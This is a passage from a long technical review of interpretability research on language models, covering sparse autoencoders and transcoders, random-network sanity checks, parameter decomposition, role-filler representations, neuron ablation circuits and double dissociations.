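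It is hard to explain a model's behavior through features without grouping some of them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. An explanation that starts from features therefore often ends with groups of features that resemble modules, except that a person has chosen their boundaries for a single prompt.

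Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which limits how far they could fit the groups to the results. They had more freedom in choosing the layer, since in *Circuit Tracing* the researchers typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

Attribution graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to some tokens rather than others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It omits the more important step of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

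### Dictionaries of different sizes

Training a dictionary always produces some list of entries. To test whether the list reflects the network or the training procedure, researchers can change the procedure and see which entries stay the same. Leask and colleagues changed the dictionary's size, reasoning that if there were one correct list, a large enough dictionary should contain it, and the entries on that list should not break down further.

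The researchers began by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 entries in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such unmatched entries generally improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Other entries duplicated existing ones and made the reconstructions worse unless the researchers removed the old versions.

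They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in another sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The original dictionary had 49,152 entries and the new one had 2,304, with about four active for each original entry. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check the breakdowns, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked which of five original entries they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

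The sparsity penalty helps explain why large dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe every coloured shape, but each description uses two of them. With nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", each description uses only one, so the penalty favours the larger dictionary even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

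The same thing can happen in the two-dimensional example. If the first two features are active together, two entries, each with strength 1, describe the result. But f₁ + f₂ also has length 1, so a single new entry along that direction would describe the same result with half the total strength. If the two features were active together often enough, training would favor adding that entry.

The breakdown of "Einstein" is weaker evidence than it seems because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions. The rest could include something specific to Einstein that no combination of "scientist" and "Germany" captures. The multiple-choice test would not have detected this, because the four wrong answers were random entries that a rough description would usually be enough to rule out.

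The evidence that small dictionaries miss things is firmer, and both results count against treating any one of these dictionaries as the network's own. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, much as pluralists about decomposition would. They do not conclude that the entries are useless or that a correct dictionary cannot exist. Ameisen and colleagues hope instead for dictionaries with several levels that could hold both broad and narrow features. Researchers would then not need to choose one size, but they would still have to show that the network uses each level.

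### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores for the entries' descriptions settle the matter. They made versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in which they replaced the learned weights with random ones. In some versions they kept the trained vectors for each token, and in others they randomised those too. They then trained sparse autoencoders on all the versions.

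A language model described 100 entries from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers marked tokens in passages and asked the language model whether the marks matched where the entry was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores were near chance.

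The control suggests that an autoencoder can find an entry for the word "serendipity" because even a random network processes the word in much the same way wherever it occurs. The description "the word serendipity" would then be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network learned in training. In support of this, Heap and colleagues found that entries in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while entries from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few.

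Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* had found that scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Their result means that a high average score cannot show that the entries reflect learned computation. They leave open whether autoencoders find some things in a trained network that are absent from a random one.

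Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network and randomised the dictionary. In one version they fixed the directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder, which determines when each entry is active. In a third they let the directions move, but only slightly. Working mainly with Google's Gemma-2-2B, they report that these restricted dictionaries did almost as well as ordinary ones:

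| Test | Restricted dictionaries | Ordinary dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Slightly" understates how much the third version can change, because its limit still lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. That leaves room to learn something, so the versions with fully fixed parts are the cleaner test. Their interpretability scores also stayed high.

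The researchers also built artificial data where they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each vector from about 20 of them. Three of four popular designs reconstructed the vectors fairly well, explaining about 67% of the variation, but found almost none of the directions, with one recovering only 3. The task was possible, since the fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

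When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably true of real features, the fourth design recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones. This is a concern for anyone looking for a rare feature, such as one for deliberate deception. Real features may be easier to find than random directions because they are related to one another, but good reconstruction alone is not evidence of this.

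### What the reconstructions leave out

Another way to test a dictionary is to put its reconstructions back into the network and measure how much worse the network performs. Leask and colleagues did this using the loss, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. On a scale where 0% is the loss with the layer's activations replaced by zeros and 100% is the loss with them unchanged, their smallest GPT-2 dictionary scored 91.5% and their largest 98%.

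These figures look better than they should because they are measured against zeroing a layer's activations, which damages the model so much. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, prefer to find the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the altered one. They cite a GPT-4 experiment that replaced one layer's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The altered model did only as well as GPT-4 would have done with 10% of its training compute. Models improve slowly late in training, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute.

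Replacing every MLP is harder still. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

A transcoder's features can be accurate even when its reconstruction is poor. The "Texas" features passed their test in the real model, whatever else the transcoder missed. But the transcoder may miss what a researcher most needs to see. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for malware, it refused, and almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

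### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues think part of the trouble is what researchers choose to split. A transcoder is a new function that imitates the network, and it may get the same results in a different way. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights.

The two-weight network from the discussion of separable beliefs is a small example. If one splits w = (4, 2) into its individual weights, both inputs need both pieces. If one splits it into (3, 3) and (1, −1), each input needs only one. Parameter decomposition searches for splits of the latter kind. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements:

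1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. Pieces that an input does not need can be removed in any combination without changing the output.
3. Each piece is as simple as possible.
4. Each input needs as few pieces as possible.

In practice, each piece of a weight matrix has the form uvᵀ, so it reads the strength of one direction, v, in its input and writes that much of another direction, u. A neuron also reads one direction and writes another, but one of these pieces can span many neurons or attention heads.

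Under the second requirement, two pieces that cancel each other both count as needed if removing either one alone ruins the answer, even if removing both changes nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues enforce this during training by searching for the combination of supposedly harmless removals, full or partial, that does the most damage. This should also discourage the splitting that affects dictionaries. If the method split one mechanism into ten narrow versions and marked only one as needed, leaving the other nine in place would make the output too large.

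Researchers tested the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed 205 for a typical token. When the researchers gave the method between half and four times the original number of pieces, the number it used, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the size of their dictionaries. This is the most encouraging result so far for finding units that do not depend on the researcher's settings, though it comes from small models.

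The pieces also span several of the parts that engineers built. One attention head in the second layer attended mostly to the previous token, as did other heads. A single pair of pieces spread across several heads accounted for much of this behaviour, so treating each head as a unit would have split one mechanism into several. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

The decomposed model still performs worse than the original. With every piece in place, it did as well as the original had after 82% of its training. When the researchers removed unneeded pieces by random amounts, it did only as well as the original had after 27%, and with only the needed pieces, after about 8% to 12%. A short search for damaging removals did moderate harm, but a longer one wrecked the output. The decomposition therefore only partly meets the second requirement, although Bushnaq and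 colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such searches would be desirable.

The pieces of the weights performed better than transcoders at a given level of sparsity when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives matched. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. This raises the question of whether to count the two signs separately, which also arises for neurons.

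More recent papers try to reduce the computing power the method needs and make its pieces easier to interpret. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026) looks only for the pieces that a network uses on a chosen set of data, which takes much less computing power than splitting the whole model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) ties the pieces more closely to activations by checking whether the active pieces of a matrix reproduce its output when each piece writes in proportion to what it reads.

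### Roles and fillers

A dictionary describes an activation vector as a sum, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding vectors for the three words, it would represent "dogs chase cats" with the same vector. Adding vectors for "subject" and "object" would not help, because both sentences contain a subject and an object.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper from August 2026, proposes that networks multiply. Each word is a filler, each position is a role, and the network represents a word in a position by the product of the two. As a toy case, let "cats" be 1 and "dogs" be 2, and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Then "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb, is

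1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2),

and "dogs chase cats" is (2, 1). When fillers are vectors too, the product is a grid that multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The network need not display such a grid openly, because the method allows for a further transformation that stretches and rotates it.

To test the idea, researchers propose a set of roles and train a model of this multiplicative form to approximate the network's activations. They then replace the real activations with the approximations and check whether the network still answers correctly. They did this for GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks that included arithmetic, logic puzzles and turning active sentences into passive ones. With roles designed for each task, GPT-OSS-20b's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal, while giving every word the same role worked less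 well.

They could also edit a single part. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product of "polite" and its role as a description of the object, then added the product of "polite" and the corresponding role for the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

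These results don't yet rule out a very long dictionary, with one entry for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". To test this, the researchers left some combinations out when fitting their approximation. If the entries were unrelated, the remaining combinations would provide no information about the missing ones, and the best strategy would be guessing which leftover word went in which leftover position. With three missing combinations, a guess would be right one time in six. The approximation did substantially better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, at least when several combinations were missing.

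The dispute between Fodor and Pylyshyn and their connectionist opponents needed this kind of evidence. On these tasks, GPT-OSS seems to represent a word in much the same way whatever its position, and to represent the position separately. Smolensky, a co-author of the paper, still holds that networks only approximate symbol systems, and he and his colleagues point to the edits that failed. Those failures might also come from a poor choice of roles or an imperfect fit, so we can't tell from the 90% figure alone which explanation is right.

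The main limitation is that people have to supply the roles. A detailed set of roles can fit a network that uses a simpler one. For example, roles that count positions from both ends of a list will also fit a network that counts only from the left. A good fit therefore shows that the activations have some structure of this kind, but not exactly which roles the network uses. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles in a small network. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a large language model on ordinary text, where there may be no obvious list of roles to check the learned ones against.

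## Evidence from switching neurons off

Knowing which inputs excite a neuron doesn't tell researchers what the rest of the network does with its output, so they also switch neurons off (ablation) or change their activations. Much of the recent case for describing networks in terms of neurons relies on these experiments, partly because a neuron's effect can be simpler than the range of inputs that excite it.

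### Many triggers, one output

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that helps produce the word "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Anyone who looked only at these inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, even though it has the same effect in both cases.

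This is possible because a neuron's output vector is fixed, and the input determines only how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context turns on. The "John" neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. Whenever the gate is open, the product is negative, so the neuron always subtracts its vector, which makes "John" more likely.

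Although the neuron's effect is simple, a researcher still needs the longer description of its triggers to predict whether it will fire on a new prompt.

An output vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so researchers also need a way to translate it into words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains an older method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would produce if the later layers added nothing. However, those layers do change the vector, and they may turn one direction into another.

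The J-lens takes this into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation. Researchers nudge the stream at some layer ℓ, record how the stream at the final layer moves, and average the response over many positions and prompts. The averages form a matrix J_ℓ, and the readout of an output vector v is

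W_U J_ℓ v,

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token. As a toy case, suppose that the stream has two dimensions, that (1, 0) scores as "John" and (0, 1) as "Mary", and that the later layers usually swap the two coordinates. A neuron that adds (0, 1) would read as "Mary" under the logit lens and as "John" under the J-lens. The J-lens would be right, because switching the neuron off would usually make "John" less likely.

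J_ℓ is an average, so the later layers may treat the vector differently on a particular prompt. The readout also lists only words the model might output, so it may reveal little about a neuron that mainly helps an attention head find the right token. Shone and Dunlap therefore had good reason to test their readings by intervening on the neurons.

### Whether one vector can mix concepts

A fixed vector can have more than one meaning. It could be the sum of a direction for "John" and a direction for "Paris", and the neuron would then add both whenever it fired. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, observe that when a neuron encodes one coherent concept, its weights give a few tokens far more extreme scores than the rest. They use this pattern to find rotations that split a neuron's weights into separate components, without running the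 model on any text. This method would be of little use if every neuron had only one component.

Shone and Dunlap found that mixtures rarely matter in practice. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with Avrahamy and colleagues' approach if a neuron's components are usually related, or if only one of them has much effect at a time. The 1% figure depends on a judgement about what counts as unrelated. It is a share of cases, not neurons, so a neuron can still have unrelated triggers, as the "John" neuron does.

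*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that few neurons mix features. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors thinks networks do compress features in the stream, where space is scarce, but that if the neurons also held overlapping features, interference would arise at both stages, and correcting the errors would probably use up more than the compression saved. Linsefors adds that parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. If this is right, learned dictionaries may suit the residual stream while neurons suit the MLPs.

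Another objection to neuron-level descriptions was that representations seem to change from layer to layer, so a catalogue of output vectors would have to list their meanings separately for each layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which lets researchers compare neurons that are far apart in the network.

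Shone and Dunlap also looked at how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Ramsey and colleagues supposed that the hidden units in networks like theirs stood for nothing in particular, which looks wrong for the facts Shone and Dunlap studied. But Shone and Dunlap's result doesn't establish functional discreteness. To do that, someone would have to remove a model's belief that John wrote the fourth Gospel without changing its other beliefs about John and the Gospels.

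### Building a circuit from neurons

Readable outputs would be of limited use if every task needed a large part of the network. Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement, and compared this with what sparse autoencoders need. They used four kinds of sentence, with beginnings ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested them on 40 other pairs.

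They ranked the neurons by an attribution score, which estimates how much each one contributes to the right verb:

score = Δa × (slope of m with respect to a).

Here Δa is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences of a pair, and m is the model's raw score for the right verb minus its raw score for the wrong verb. The difference m equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, which Yao and colleagues averaged in Pythia-1b. If a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 0.5 after "The parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to m, the neuron's score is (3 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5.

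The slope can change as the activation changes, so an estimate based on a single slope may be wrong. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which holds parts of the nonlinear steps at the values they take on the given sentence. Most of the calculation is then linear, so one slope is enough. The gated MLP, however, still multiplies two readings of the stream. Doubling the stream quadruples their product, so the usual formula counts each neuron's contribution twice, and RelP halves the result to correct for this. These approximations affect only the choice of neurons, because the researchers ran every final test on the original model.

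Those tests used two scores. Let m(C) be the value of m when the chosen neurons work normally and all the others stay at their average activations. Let m(rest) be the value when the chosen neurons stay at their averages and the others work normally, m(none) the value when every neuron stays at its average, and m(full) the value in the unaltered model. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(full) − m(none)]

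completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(full) − m(none)].

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the unaltered model favours the right verb by 4 and the fully averaged one by 0. If the chosen neurons alone give 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. If the remaining neurons alone give 2, completeness is 0.5, so the network has another route to the right verb that the circuit leaves out.

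About 200 neurons, in a model with 458,752, brought both scores close to perfect. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence is counted twice. Circuits made of autoencoder features had been somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons with integrated gradients, but the two were about equal with RelP. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons again came close to the autoencoders, even when the dictionary had 65,000 entries instead of 16,000.

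This is strong evidence against the assumption that neurons are too tangled for circuit research, at least for subject-verb agreement. It also means that researchers who use learned dictionaries should show that the extra effort of training them is worthwhile. Arora and colleagues complain that earlier circuit research rarely compared dictionaries fairly with neurons. But a neuron circuit of equal size can still be harder to interpret. One agreement neuron fires on plural subjects in English at one pole, while the automated description of its other pole is "presence of the token 'podem'", a Portuguese verb form. The circuit also includes only MLP neurons, and the attention heads kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons do not explain how the subject's number reaches the verb.

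### A state capital in 23 neurons

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment that Lindsey and colleagues had done with learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method picked out 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into groups for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups among Haiku's features.

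The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but scaling the "state" group did not. The researchers also varied a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions. In most of them, this alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

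The agreement between the two studies is impressive because they used different models and methods. It would be stronger evidence if the method had found the groups without help, but Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for. They also left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the final account. The changes in the model's answers show that the remaining 23 neurons matter in roughly the way their labels suggest, but not that the other 234 are unimportant.

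### Three measures from Qwen

Tigges and colleagues tested neurons more generally, without choosing a task. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, and reported three main numbers, each with its own baseline.

To find out how many neurons the model needs, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for each token, and zeroed the other 92.2%. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss had been 2.0, this rise would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from about 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a small change for so much removal, but Bushnaq and colleagues' warning applies here too, since a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in training compute.

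Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This matters because these strong activations are also the easiest to describe. The finding doesn't show that they have clear meanings, since a network in which every strong activation was an arbitrary mixture could produce the same result.

To study what neurons mean, Tigges and colleagues looked at the circuits around each one. They grouped a neuron's activations into "modes", according to which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, has a Colorado mode and a rare tornado mode. This result fits Cammarata's estimate of 90% for another Qwen model. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

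They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This task is fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the American West" would do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.

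A judge that is highly accurate on such a test can also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag about 50,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

The third measure tests whether a description can stand in for the neuron. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then supplied activations that a model had simulated from the description alone. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage in the range of strong activations. On this scale, 0% is the model's performance with the neuron ablated, and 100% is the most the procedure could restore, rather than the performance of the untouched model. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10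 units and the procedure could restore at most 8, a 73% recovery would be 5.8 units, or 58% of the total damage.

This is the most demanding of the three tests, because the simulated activations have to be roughly right token by token, and errors matter in proportion to their effect on the model. But it measures only the damage from replacing a single neuron with its simulation. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once, the errors might cancel or build up, and we can't determine which from one neuron's score.

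The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to make this possible.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that all such results depend on the texts used. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so testingthewaters would like to see the tests repeated on gibberish, on attempts to get past a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. The post also suggests a stricter baseline, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. For "Colorado", a reader of the prompt could often guess that the neuron would fire. The neurons most worth explaining are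 those whose activity the prompt doesn't make obvious.

### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% figure comes from one model, and inneratom-ai tested whether it generalises. In 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, they measured the share of neurons each model must keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

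The number of neurons rose all the same. The largest Gemma 3 has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so a smaller share of them is a much larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
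| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are probably too high. The procedure keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, and some strong activations have little effect. Zeroing a neuron can also push a network into states it never normally enters, which may do damage that replacing the activation with its average would not. Comparing models of different sizes is further complicated because larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller allowance. These factors could explain some of the twentyfold increase but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

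The study also helps show how much of the 92.2% is due to expert routing. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. These percentages all exclude neurons in the experts that the router did not choose, which are in effect already switched off.

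Routing can't fully explain sparsity, because the largest Gemma 3 has no router and can still do without 78.5% of its neurons on a given token. Routing may explain some of the difference between 21.5% and 12%, but the comparison doesn't show how much because the two models also differ in training data and design. Inneratom-ai's clustering check on two other models suggested that routing may matter more for how selective individual neurons appear.

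### Readable parts and short explanations

Arora and colleagues found that a model needs only 200 neurons for agreement, while inneratom-ai found that a model of similar size needs more than 100,000 for each token. The two experiments measured different things. Arora and colleagues set the unwanted neurons to their averages over similar sentences. A neuron that prepares the model for a verb, and is equally active in all of those sentences, keeps its usual value and is left out of the circuit. So the 200 neurons explain why the model produces "are" instead of "is", but not why it produces a verb at all. By contrast, inneratom-ai zeroed the unwanted neurons and counted everything that contributes to the prediction.

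An explanation of a single contrast can therefore be fairly short even in a large model, and many practical questions are about contrasts, such as why a model refused one request and accepted another that was nearly identical. A full account of one token would be much longer. If each of 286,000 neurons had a ten-word description, the account would come to nearly three million words, about five times the length of *War and Peace*, though every sentence in it might be true and easy to understand. Even if only 1% of those neurons each added two unrelated concepts, there would be almost 3,000 mixtures to sort out.

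When Arora and colleagues traced the links between 1,000 agreement neurons, they needed about 100,000 links to keep faithfulness above 80%. A list of neuron descriptions leaves those links out, so it can't resolve Nanda's worry about harmful combinations.

Defenders of neurons can fairly reply that nobody explains a large system by listing its parts. If 5,000 of the active neurons all indicate that the text is a legal document, one sentence covers them. Researchers would have to test whether most of the 286,000 fall into groups like this, and Arora and colleagues list better ways of grouping neurons among the main things circuit research lacks. A group would be useful if researchers could replace its members' separate activations with a single number, for how "legal" the text is, without raising the loss much. If a few hundred such numbers could replace all the active neurons, the model would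 have a short explanation as well as readable parts. If it took 100,000, readable neurons would still help answer narrow questions, but an account of the whole model would be too long for anyone to read.

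## Evidence from disabling groups of neurons

Researchers can test whether a group of neurons forms a larger part, such as a language system, by disabling the neurons together and seeing which abilities suffer. Neuropsychologists reason similarly about patients who have lost some abilities but kept others after brain damage. Researchers disagree about how to choose the neurons and how to interpret the effects of disabling them.

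### Localisers and double dissociations

Neuroscientists often identify brain regions with a localiser, a pair of conditions that differ in how much they engage the ability of interest and in as little else as possible. To find the language network, they record brain activity while people read sentences and lists of non-words. Both conditions involve looking at letters, so regions that only handle vision should respond about equally to each. Regions that respond more to sentences are candidates for the language network.

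A localiser shows which regions are active, but not which abilities depend on them, so researchers also study the effects of damage. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. This single dissociation doesn't show that walking and running use different joints, because running may just demand more of the same one. Similarly, a patient with poor long-term memory and normal short-term memory might have damage to one system that both kinds of memory use, but that long-term memory demands more of.

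A second patient with the opposite pattern would make that explanation much less plausible. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation, which many researchers treat as the best initial evidence for separate modules. These researchers often also count cases in which damage impairs both abilities, but one much more than the other.

### Dissociations without modules

Some patients read abstract words such as "fact" worse than concrete words such as "cup", and others show the reverse. One explanation is that the brain has a module for each kind of word. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) got the same pattern from a neural network with no such modules.

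The network learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Spelling units fed an intermediate layer, which fed units for features of meaning, such as whether something is soft or found in a kitchen. The meaning units also exchanged signals with a set of "clean-up" units, which helped turn a nearly correct pattern into the correct one. Damage to the connections from the spelling units mostly impaired performance on abstract words, while damage to the clean-up connections mostly impaired performance on concrete words.

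*Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features, so they made better use of the clean-up loop and depended less on the route from spelling. Both kinds of word used both pathways, but to different degrees.

Random damage to a single pathway could also produce a deficit in either abstract or concrete words. Malharin and colleagues found this again in a simpler network with only spelling units and meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they cut connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Cutting connections among the meaning units impaired performance only on concrete words.

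*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such opposite cases as the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough copies of one network at random, a few will be unusually bad at one task and a few at the other. Someone who saw only those copies would wrongly infer two modules. Double dissociations can also mislead researchers about systems that do have modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports an experiment in which damaging a simple electrical system produced double dissociations, and argues that these typically fail to reveal a system's real modules. The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general rule for finding cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits.

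Researchers who study language models can deal with the bell-curve problem by reporting averages over many tasks and models instead of extreme cases. The problem of unequal dependence is harder to avoid, because even a reliable average shows only that two kinds of task depend on some neurons to different degrees, not that those neurons are dedicated to either.

### Language-selective units

In *The LLM Language Network*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the language localiser to language models. They gave the models sentences and lists of non-words, and selected the units whose activations differed most reliably between the two. Ablating those units significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). The units also predicted human brain activity better than random units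 did. AlKhamissi and colleagues got mixed results when they looked for reasoning units in the same way.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object that AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the units by setting their activations to zero, which can put a model in an abnormal state. Some outlier units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. If the localiser selected a few of these, the damage would show that the units are fragile without showing that they form a language network.

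This criticism is only partly convincing. A test of how reliably a unit's activations differ accounts for their variability, so multiplying all the unit's activations by 20 would not change the result, and large activations alone shouldn't get a unit selected. But a few units with unusually large activations could still be selected for other reasons, and a random comparison set might contain none. A better experiment would use comparison units with similarly large activations and check that ablating the selected units leaves other abilities, such as arithmetic, intact.

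### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They chose four domains to match four networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20 tasks covering arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world (9 tasks), and reasoning about other people (9 tasks). They did not use a localiser, and their main experiments did not use zeroing.

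Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers. One social pair asks how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. One physical pair asks whether a rubber duck will float and whether an iron chain will. The researchers used only pairs in which the model answered both problems correctly, and dropped a task for any model that got fewer than 60% of the task's pairs right.

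They then scored neurons with attribution patching, much as Arora and colleagues did for agreement. This method multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the answer. They added up the scores for each task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons each, that means about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Even tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce, since two random sets would share about two.

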